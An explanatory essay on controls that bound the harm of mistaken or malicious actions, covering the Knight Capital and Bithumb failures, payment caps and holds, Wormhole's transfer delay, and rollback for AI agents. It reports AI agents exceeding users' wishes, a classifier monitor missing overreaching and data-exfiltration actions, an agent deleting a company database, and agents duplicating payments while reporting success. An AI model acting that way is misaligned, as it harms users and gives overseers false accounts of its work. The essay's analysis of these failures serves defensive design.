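A firm can lose a check without noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a control in its order router because another system already did the same job. A software bug switched off three more controls too. Four months later, the router generated about 600 orders a second for a single client's trade, producing more than a million before staff stopped it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the monitoring teams received no alert, just as on a day with no problems, because the control that would have sent one was off.

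Something similar happened at Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, with far larger sums. On 6 February 2026, it meant to give customers cash rewards of 2,000 won, a little over a dollar, according to The Business Standard's *South Korean crypto firm accidentally sends $44b in bitcoins to users*. An employee entered bitcoin as the unit instead of won. The exchange credited about 620,000 bitcoins to 249 users, The Korea Times (2026) reported. The credited bitcoins were worth about $44 billion, and Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins.

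Bithumb's chief executive told parliament that the company used to require several approvals for such payouts but had left that step out when it upgraded its system. When a lawmaker asked whether the same mistake could have credited 10 million bitcoins, the chief executive agreed that in theory it could, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

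Bithumb restricted the affected accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7% of the coins, but customers had already sold 1,788 of them. The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users* reported that the price of bitcoin on the exchange briefly fell 17%. Bithumb later paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation.

Like the Citigroup trader, the Bithumb employee got the unit wrong. Several of Citigroup's checks detected the problem, and the trader overrode the ones that could be overridden. Bithumb apparently had no check that compared the payout with the plan, or even with the number of bitcoins the exchange owned. Comparing the payout with the exchange's holdings would have caused no false alarms, since an exchange has no honest reason to give away more than it has.

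South Korea's Financial Services Commission then inspected the country's five major exchanges. Its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reported that most had inadequate controls over payouts that staff enter by hand. The commission is requiring an automatic check that blocks a payout if the unit or quantity differs from the plan, a cross-check by a third party, and more approvals for larger amounts.

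### Approval by habit

More approvals only help if the people giving them pay attention, and AI tools provide some of the best measurements of whether they do. Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that uses a language model to write software and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

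A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user would approve 97%. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, so repetition seems to have made testers worse at catching dangerous commands.

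The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own code. But users behave similarly in real work. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off entirely. False alarms can lead to misses because people who are tired of a check turn it off.

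Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. (Another option is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools.) Some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the classifier. The rest first go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it for longer before deciding.

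Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
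| Misses on real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

This is the trade-off from the bank example in a real system. The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

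False alarms also disrupt work less here than in a system that stops whenever an action is blocked. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code). The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, and the classifier wrongly treats the request as permission.

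The classifier's information is also limited by design. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the commands' results, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

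In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so requiring both to approve would have reduced the miss rate only from 11% to 10.4%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents run for longer without interruption.

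There is still a good case for human approval. The classifier usually errs by misjudging what the user wanted, which the user knows best. People also seem to pay more attention when there is more to judge. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People who only have to do this a few times a day are more likely to read what they are approving.

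## Limits on amount and speed

When a check lets a bad action through, the loss depends on how much that action can move and how many more can follow before somebody intervenes. A designer can cap the size of each action, the total over a period, the amount that reaches any one recipient, or the rate of actions. Thieves can get around each of these limits, and faulty programs sometimes do so by accident.

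### Caps on each action and on the total

A cap on each action limits the largest single loss. It works well against typing mistakes such as an extra zero, because people usually make them once. It works less well against a thief, who can split one large theft into many small payments. Suppose a bank refuses any payment above £1,000. A thief who gets into an account holding £20,000 can still empty it with 20 payments. With a cap of £500 he needs 40, which is hardly an obstacle if a program sends them.

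Splitting carries some risk for the thief, since each payment gives the bank another chance to notice. If each payment had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, 20 payments would raise at least one about 64% of the time. But an alarm only saves money if somebody acts on it before the last payment goes out.

If each payment is capped at c, a thief can still take up to n × c by making n payments, and they choose n. A cumulative limit of C solves this problem by capping the total, so the thief can take at most C, however they divide it.

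This works only if the bank keeps a single count. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, has found firms that did not. Its *Market Access Controls*, an older set of inspection findings, describes how a broker can unknowingly multiply a customer's limit by providing several accounts, user names or trading platforms, each with its own limit. One firm had given individual trader IDs at an affiliated broker hundreds of millions of dollars of buying power each. The total was several billion dollars, and the firm had no data to justify the amounts.

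Limits can also fail when payments are still in progress. Suppose a program sends ten payments of £900 at once. If the bank compares each one with the day's total before adding any of the others, all ten pass a £1,000 daily limit. The bank can avoid this by adding each payment to the total when the order arrives and subtracting it if the payment fails. FINRA found a milder version of this problem at a firm whose system let a customer place one order over the credit limit before the hard block took effect. The customer could therefore exceed the stated limit by as much as the size of that order.

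A thief can also wait for the count to restart. If the limit is £1,000 per calendar day, he can send £1,000 at 23:59 and another £1,000 at 00:01. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this, though he can still send another £1,000 24 hours later.

### Caps on each recipient

A cap on each recipient limits how much any one account can receive. It helps against a thief who has only one receiving account, and against a program that keeps paying the same supplier by mistake. A thief can get round it by using more accounts, often those of "money mules", people who let criminals move money through accounts in their names. With a cap of £500 per recipient per day, he needs 40 mules to empty the £20,000 account in a day. Recruiting 40 mules is much harder than sending 40 payments, so this cap protects the account better than a £500 cap on each payment.

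A stricter version allows payments only to recipients on an approved list. The thief then has to add his own account to the list, so the bank has to protect the list from unauthorized changes, as with any limit customers can change.

### The token bucket

The simplest rate limit allows a fixed amount per hour, but legitimate spending is uneven. A customer who pays nothing for a week may need to spend £400 in one afternoon. Engineers often handle this with a token bucket, an algorithm that allows a burst and then a steady rate.

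The bucket holds at most B tokens. The system adds tokens at a rate r whenever the bucket has room. Each payment uses one token per pound. If the bucket holds too few tokens, the system refuses or delays the payment.

It follows that the loss has a ceiling. Suppose a thief gets in and somebody stops him after a time T. The bucket holds at most B tokens when he starts, and the system adds at most rT more while he is active. He cannot spend tokens that were never in the bucket, so the most he can take is

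B + rT

He can take that much if the bucket is full when he starts and he spends the new tokens as they arrive. For example, if B is £500 and r is £25 an hour, these are the largest possible losses:

| Time until somebody stops the thief | From the burst | From the refill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £500 | £4 | £504 |
| 1 hour | £500 | £25 | £525 |
| 1 day | £500 | £600 | £1,100 |
| 1 week | £500 | £4,200 | £4,700 |

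If somebody stops the thief within an hour, nearly all the loss comes from the burst, and a lower rate would save almost nothing. If the theft lasts a week, the refill accounts for almost 90% of the loss, so a lower rate or faster detection would save much more. T runs until the payments stop, which can be long after somebody first notices them.

A token bucket also differs from a daily cap. With a burst of £1,000 and a rate of £1,000 a day, it can let £2,000 through in 24 hours, because the full burst and a day's refill can both be spent. To keep the total to £1,000 in any 24 hours, the burst and one day's refill together must not exceed £1,000. A burst of £400 and a rate of £25 an hour would meet this limit.

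Tokens can also represent actions, such as requests to a website or orders to a stock exchange. The possible loss then also depends on the size of each action. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) gave the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the problem, the program can send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A token bucket that allowed a burst of 100 orders and then 10 a second would let through 100 + 10 × 120 = 1,300 orders, worth $7.8 million.

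A thief can get around a rate limit by keeping his payments below the permitted rate, and can continue until someone notices. A cumulative limit over a longer period, such as a month, caps how much he can take in that time.

### Limits that let customers skip a check

In these examples, the limit backs up a check, but contactless cards and some online payments use a limit in place of a check, as the card companies' floor limits did.

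European law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The customer has to provide at least two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a card) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) exempts some small payments. The table compares its limits with the ones that applied in the UK until March 2026, as the law firm Linklaters describes them.

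| Exemption | Most per payment | Running limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| EU, contactless in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| EU, remote (such as online) | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
| UK until March 2026, contactless in a shop | £100 | £300 in total, or five payments |

Unlike a floor limit, the running limit restricts repeated small purchases, but it allows more spending than it appears to. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the limit applies to either the total spent or the number of payments, not both. A provider that counts payments can allow five of €50 each, or €250 in total. A provider that uses the total counts only previous payments, so on the regulation's wording a customer who has already spent €150 could apparently spend another €50 without a PIN. The EBA does not count refused payments towards the limit.

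Some exemptions have no limit on the amount. A customer can pay a transport fare or parking fee at an unattended machine without authentication. Customers can also keep a list of trusted recipients. The bank must authenticate the customer when they create or change the list, but may then skip authentication for payments to anyone on it. If a fraudster persuades the customer to add him, later payments to him can go through without another check.

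### Limits that depend on the fraud rate

For larger remote payments, the EU ties the limit to how much fraud the provider has. A provider may skip authentication if it judges the payment to be low risk and its fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission set these maximum rates:

| Largest exempt payment | Fraud rate for cards | Fraud rate for transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
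| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments over 90 days divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type. A fraudulent payment still counts if the provider later recovers the money. Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in 90 days, of which €500,000 is fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €800,000, the rate is 0.08% and the provider must report this to the authorities immediately. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop exempting payments above €100. It can exempt them again after one quarter at or below 0.06%.

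This arrangement is sensible because a provider that misses more fraud has to authenticate more payments. But it reacts slowly, and the fraud rate covers authenticated payments as well as exempt ones. Suppose exempt payments make up 10% of a provider's card business and have a fraud rate of 0.4%, while the rest have a rate of 0.01%. The overall rate is 0.049%, so the provider can still exempt payments of up to €250, even though fraud is 40 times as common among the exempt payments.

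The exemption also sets no limit on the total of successive payments. A thief could try one €90 payment after another, and the provider would have to recognise the pattern to stop them. The regulation does require the provider to check for abnormal spending, signs of malware and unusual locations, among other things, before exempting a payment.

### The UK removes its contactless amounts

On 19 March 2026 the FCA removed the fixed monetary limits on contactless card payments. Its *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* (2026) now lets a provider skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as low risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that, under the FCA's guidance, a provider can still judge risk by the size of the payment, the running total or the number of payments in a row. It can also consider the customer's location and usual spending. A significant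 rise in contactless fraud could be a sign that the provider is exempting payments that do not qualify.

So far the change has had little practical effect. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says contactless cards still have a £100 limit per payment, and customers have to enter a PIN after a certain number of payments or after spending at most £300. Payments above £100 would also require changes to shops' terminals and the industry's rules. Phone payments have no fixed £100 limit because the phone verifies the customer each time, for example by fingerprint.

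The case for letting banks choose their own contactless limits is that a bank that sets its limit too high bears much of the cost. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* confirms that banks must still refund customers for unauthorised payments, such as those made with a stolen card. The FCA also encourages banks to let customers set a lower limit or turn contactless off.

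The EU's amounts remain in force because its new payment package is not yet law (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

Researchers have bypassed contactless limits by misleading the shop's terminal about whether the customer had been verified. In 2020 David Basin, Ralf Sasse and Jorge Toro-Pozo of ETH Zurich showed that they could make Visa contactless payments above the limit without a PIN by interfering with the messages about how the customer had been verified. A year later, researchers at the universities of Birmingham and Surrey made a £1,000 payment from a locked iPhone by exploiting a feature meant for ticket gates. In both cases, a cumulative limit at the bank could still have bounded the loss if it covered all payments, not just those without authentication.

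### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because a program kept sending orders and no automatic limit stopped it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete, so the counter was in effect a cumulative limit on each order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program, which removed this limit from Power Peg, and did not test whether the function still worked.

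In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth, and no one else reviewed the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. On the eighth server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

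After the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders triggered the old code. Over about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped very few orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

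By the end, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in another 74. Many of the unwanted trades went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit on its gross position (the value of shares owned plus shares owed). But Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders.

Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. If the limit had stopped the router then, and the loss had been proportional to the position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. If a person had stopped the router after one minute, the loss would have been about $10 million. The actual pace was surely uneven, but even a large error in these rough estimates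 would leave both losses far below $460 million.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. But their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions came from.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, which increased r in the formula before T had ended.

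Knight did have automatic limits elsewhere. It could shut down certain strategies in one trading group when their losses became too large. It also limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but this limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. In October 2011, another Knight system had used leftover test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

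Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said brokers must ask about every component "what safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause".

### What US brokers must have in place

The SEC brought the Knight case under Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010. At that time, some brokers let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name without applying any controls. The rule ended this practice, known as "naked" access, by requiring brokers to apply controls to orders before they reach the market.

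Each broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The threshold must be cumulative, so that small orders add up. The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication, checking orders both individually and over a short period. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

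With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule does not specify the thresholds, so a broker must choose them and show that they are reasonable. In their review, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that it complied.

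Brokers still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 inspection report, describes firms that set thresholds too high for their type of business or could not explain how they had chosen them. Some firms relied on separate control systems without considering a customer's total activity across them. Others excluded certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price limit had excluded the 212 orders.

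Some firms also let an exchange or trading platform set their thresholds, or used a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. This can leave a firm with a limit it cannot rely on. In the older findings, some firms did not know their own thresholds and could not monitor how much of each threshold they had used during the day.

### Setting a limit

A firm can set the rate by starting with the largest loss it can afford, L. In the token bucket formula, B + rT must not exceed L, so the highest acceptable rate r is (L − B) / T.

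Suppose a small business can afford to lose £30,000, sometimes has to pay £20,000 at once, and would detect and stop a fraud within two days. The highest rate is (£30,000 − £20,000) / 2, or £5,000 a day. If the business normally pays out £8,000 a day, this limit will block honest payments. Checking the bank statement more often could reduce T to one day and allow a rate of £10,000 a day. The business could also exempt payments to an approved list of employees and suppliers. If it sometimes had to pay £40,000 at once, no rate would satisfy the formula, and it would need a separate check for its largest payments.

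The other way to set a limit is to start from what honest users do. FINRA recommends basing limits on a firm's business, its past orders, and how easily the market can absorb a large order. A limit slightly above the largest honest use causes little inconvenience and restricts a thief or faulty program as much as possible. One broker in the older findings had set its limit so high that it would stop only orders larger than 500% of the stock's average daily trading volume.

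A limit that is too low also has drawbacks, which depend on what happens when somebody reaches it. At a shop, the customer usually just enters a PIN, which takes a few seconds, but the delays add up. UK Finance counted 19.2 billion contactless card payments in 2025. If a lower limit required a PIN for another 1% of them, and each PIN took ten seconds, customers would spend about 530,000 more hours a year at the till. The present £100 limit probably inconveniences few people, since the average contactless payment is just under £18.

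A hard limit with no alternative can do more damage. If a bank refuses a company's payroll, the employees do not get paid on time. If a broker blocks an honest order, the price may move before the customer can trade. The Federal Reserve's overdraft caps caused similar problems for some healthy banks. FINRA acknowledged in its older findings that it is difficult to stop mistaken orders without "unduly inhibiting trading".

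Users who keep reaching a limit will ask for it to be raised, and the increase may become permanent by accident. FINRA found that some brokers raised limits temporarily, for instance before a busy trading day, and then did not lower them again. It recommends that firms require approval for each increase, record the reason and restore the original limit afterwards. If software restores limits automatically, firms should test that it works.

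## Delay and reversal

A rate limit slows down a thief or a faulty program, but a waiting period can prevent the harm altogether. It splits an irreversible action into two steps and puts the reversible one first. For example, when a user deletes a file, the computer can hide it at once and erase the data a month later, which gives the user a month to restore the file.

The delay, however long, saves the file only if a person or a program notices the mistake and cancels the deletion before time runs out. Suppose the delay is 48 hours, and the only person who would notice checks once a week. If the mistake is equally likely to happen at any time, she will be in time in two cases out of seven, or about 29%. If she checks every day, she will always be in time.

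### Delayed deletion at Railway

Railway hosts software and data for other companies, which store their data on disks called volumes. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the company gives customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume:

1. A user asks to delete the volume. The server checks that the user has access and is an administrator, and asks for a second authentication factor if the user has set one up.
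2. The server records a deletion time 48 hours ahead. The data stays on the disk.
3. The server emails the administrators, so that they can step in.
4. A background program waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end. It runs on Temporal, a system that keeps a history of each such program, so a crash does not lose the timer.
5. If somebody cancels, the program clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
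6. Otherwise, it disconnects the volume from the customer's software, has the host machine destroy the data, and tidies up the database records.

The email matters because the person who made the mistake may not have noticed. It is less useful at the weekend, since the window for a deletion made on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening.

If the program hits an error, it clears the deletion time and reports the failure, which is the safer way to fail. But the published code skips the delay if the request does not specify one, or if the record of who made the request is missing. Delaying whenever information is missing would be safer. This matters most for deletions by software, such as the AI agent that deleted PocketOS's database in 2026, because a program may have no instruction to request a delay.

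### Holds on suspicious payments

Delaying a payment is more disruptive than delaying a deletion because somebody is usually waiting for the money. British law therefore allows banks to delay payments only when they suspect fraud. A payment within the UK must normally arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank take until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, so it can hold a payment ordered on Monday until Friday. To do this, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day after it receives the order.

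The bank may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and it must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

Talking to the customer does not always help. The business owners whom Feezan Hameed deceived would probably have confirmed their payments, because they thought he worked for the bank. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, goes further in such cases. It lets the police order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the police reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The person can still ask for money for living expenses. The police are supposed to use these orders only as a last resort, because the orders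 override people's decisions about their own money.

Singapore's major banks also delay payments based on amount. Since October 2025, they have held online transfers for 24 hours, or rejected them, if they would take more than half the money out of an account with at least S$50,000. The banks add up transfers over 24 hours, so a thief can't avoid the control by splitting the payment, though he can still take just under half the money at once.

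A separate delay protects the settings. For 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, the bank must block high-risk changes such as adding a payee or raising a transfer limit. Customers can change their own limits, so without the delay a thief who registered his own phone could raise them immediately. The bank alerts the customer during the wait.

### A blockchain bridge that queues large transfers

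On most blockchains, no central operator can reverse a transfer, so any delay has to come before the transfer goes through. Wormhole is a bridge, a service that moves digital tokens between blockchains. In February 2022 a thief exploited a flaw in its software and took about $320 million. Nineteen companies called Guardians watch the blockchains, and at least 13 must sign a transfer before it can go through. A limit called the Governor backs up this check.

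Wormhole's design document, *0007 governor*, sets a 24-hour delay for every transfer at or above a size threshold, which is set for each blockchain. Smaller transfers count towards a rolling 24-hour limit for the blockchain they leave. Any that would exceed the limit wait until earlier transfers drop out of the 24-hour window, and Wormhole (2024) promises that none waits longer than 24 hours.

The amounts vary widely and change often. One release doubled Ethereum's daily limit to $200 million, according to Wormhole's release notes. Another raised the threshold for large Ethereum transfers from $5 million to $20 million, NewReleases reports. For Solana, a smaller blockchain, version 2.56.2 of Wormhole's software set a daily limit of $20 million and a threshold of $1 million. A thief who could forge transfers from Solana could immediately send about $20 million in pieces of just under $1 million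 each, but would have to wait to send the rest.

While a transfer waits, each Guardian can investigate it and delete it from its own queue. *0007 governor* explains that seven deletions are enough to block a transfer, because that leaves only 12 Guardians to sign it. Thirteen Guardians can also release a transfer early. Stopping a transfer therefore takes fewer Guardians than releasing one early, which is sensible because a delayed honest transfer can still go ahead later.

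If the Guardians do nothing, the thief gets the rest of the money a day later. The Governor is therefore weaker than a hard cumulative limit, which would keep blocking the transfers. The Governor selects transfers by size, so the Guardians still have to work out which ones are fraudulent. Wormhole's *Core Security Assumptions*, last updated in July 2026, nevertheless describes the Governor as delaying "suspicious transfers".

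The limits also affected honest users. Wormhole reported that by 2024 several blockchains were often close to their daily limit, in many cases because traders were moving money out and back again. Wormhole now subtracts incoming transfers from outgoing ones for some stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. If $15 million leaves a blockchain and $12 million arrives, only $3 million counts towards the limit. This reduces delays without raising the limit.

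### Rollback and compensating actions

Once an action has taken effect, there are two ways to reverse it. A rollback restores an earlier copy of the data, as if the action had never happened. A compensating action is a new action that offsets the old one, as a refund offsets a charge. Bookkeepers correct a wrong entry this way, adding an opposite entry instead of erasing the first.

Rollback is more complete, but it needs a saved copy and control over the system that holds the data. A shop can restore its own database, but not the customer's bank account. A refund returns the money, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of AI agents that repeat actions by mistake, counts a duplicate charge as an error even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

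Database researchers developed a systematic way to use compensating actions. An ordinary database transaction makes all of its changes or none of them, often by locking the data until it finishes. If the transaction takes hours, other users may have to wait that long for the data. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem of Princeton University proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, each with a compensating action. They called the sequence a saga.

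Suppose a travel website has to make three bookings with three companies:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for £300 | Cancel it and get £270 back |
| 2 | Book a hotel for £400 | Cancel it and get £400 back |
| 3 | Reserve a car | Cancel the reservation |

The first two steps succeed, but no cars are available, so the website cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For instance, the hotel may have given a discount to customers with a flight. The saga ends either with all three bookings or with every completed booking cancelled.

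The second outcome differs slightly from never having started, because the customer has lost £30 and the airline may have turned away another passenger while the website held the last seat. The website can reduce such losses by doing the hardest step to reverse last. If the flight is non-refundable, the website should make sure that the hotel and car are available before booking it.

A cancellation can also fail, for instance if the hotel's system is down. The website then has to keep trying or get a person to help. It has to record the completed steps somewhere a crash won't erase them, so that it can look up what to cancel.

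### Undo for AI agents

AI agents need both kinds of reversal because they change files on their own machine and data held by other services, but few systems offer either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines the two. The agent works in an isolated sandbox. Between actions, Planarian can freeze the sandbox, save its files and running programs, and record how many requests the agent has sent to outside services. To return to a saved point, it first runs compensating actions for the requests sent after that point, in reverse order, much like a saga. It then restores the saved sandbox.

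For example, before an agent changes a database, Planarian saves the old values of the affected rows. Afterwards it records which rows are new. It can then undo the change by restoring the old values and deleting the new rows. It refuses any request that it cannot compensate. So far, the researchers have built the outside part only for databases, so an agent could not send an email through it.

The method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If an agent changes a price from £10 to £12 and a colleague then raises it to £15, restoring the old value would set the price to £10 and erase the colleague's change.

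In a test on 50 database tasks, saving after every request and then rolling back added 3% to the total time. Saving only the sandbox added 1% on nine system-administration tasks. These tests measured speed by replaying recorded actions, so they do not show how often somebody would notice a harmful action in time to undo it. In a separate test, an agent that could go back to saved points scored 15 times as much in a Mario game, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft.

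*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rollback to help agents finish long engineering tasks. The system saves the agent's files and its context, the text that the language model works from. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note.

With GPT-5.4, restoring both the agent's context and its files raised the success rate on 82 tasks from 62.2% without rollback to 87.8%. Restoring only the context lowered it to 43.9%, probably because the agent then worked from a description that no longer matched its files. Another test started from 50 runs in which the agent had already failed repeatedly. The agent recovered in 30% of them with rollback and 8% without.

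An automatic checker helped the agent notice its mistakes by reporting the first unmet requirement each time it submitted its work. Agents often lack such help or ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error was in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have failed again. An AI model made these judgements, and the researchers have not yet measured how well they agree with human ones.

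*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that rollback could also give users less reason to watch their agents if someone else bears the cost of reversing mistakes.

### Restoring an agent can repeat an action

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot undo a request to an outside service. Other systems have the same limitation, and it can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays Bob $500, and the software then restores the agent to a point before the payment. This erases the agent's record of the payment but doesn't reverse the payment itself, so the agent pays Bob another $500.

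In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on simulated services, including a bank. The agent repeated a completed action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The bank's safeguard against duplicate payments failed because it relied on each payment's reference number, and the restored agent generated a new one. The researchers propose logging irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log and return the old result if the request was the same. They have not yet built or tested this.

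The reference number in this example is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Keys also help when an agent does not know whether its request succeeded. Li ran 25,930 tests in which agents used simulated services, and most of the tests included faults such as lost replies. When a reply was lost but the agent could look up the result, the strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still on its way, they found no result and repeated the action in 56% of cases, and both requests then took effect.

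Waiting before retrying prevents duplicate actions only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the share of tests with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reported success in 90% of the tests in which they had duplicated an action, so an agent's report is poor evidence that nothing needs undoing.

Keys work less well if the agent rewrites its request. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code had failed after making some of its changes, usually in a simulated shopping app. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. Twenty of these attempts duplicated an action, four destroyed data, and six made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. In a trial with 17 cases, asking the model to supply keys did not noticeably reduce harm, because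 the model made up a new key for the same action.

These results are compatible. A key helps if the second request carries the same one, but an agent that has been restored or has rewritten its code often uses a different one. Having software outside the agent assign and remember the keys is safer. However, no key can prevent a first order for the wrong product.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks for building agents and found that one, CrewAI, repeated completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. Khan also found that when several processes resumed the same paused task at once, a single human approval could release the action once for each process. A fix that marks the approval as used in a shared record let one process continue and refused the others before they ran anything.

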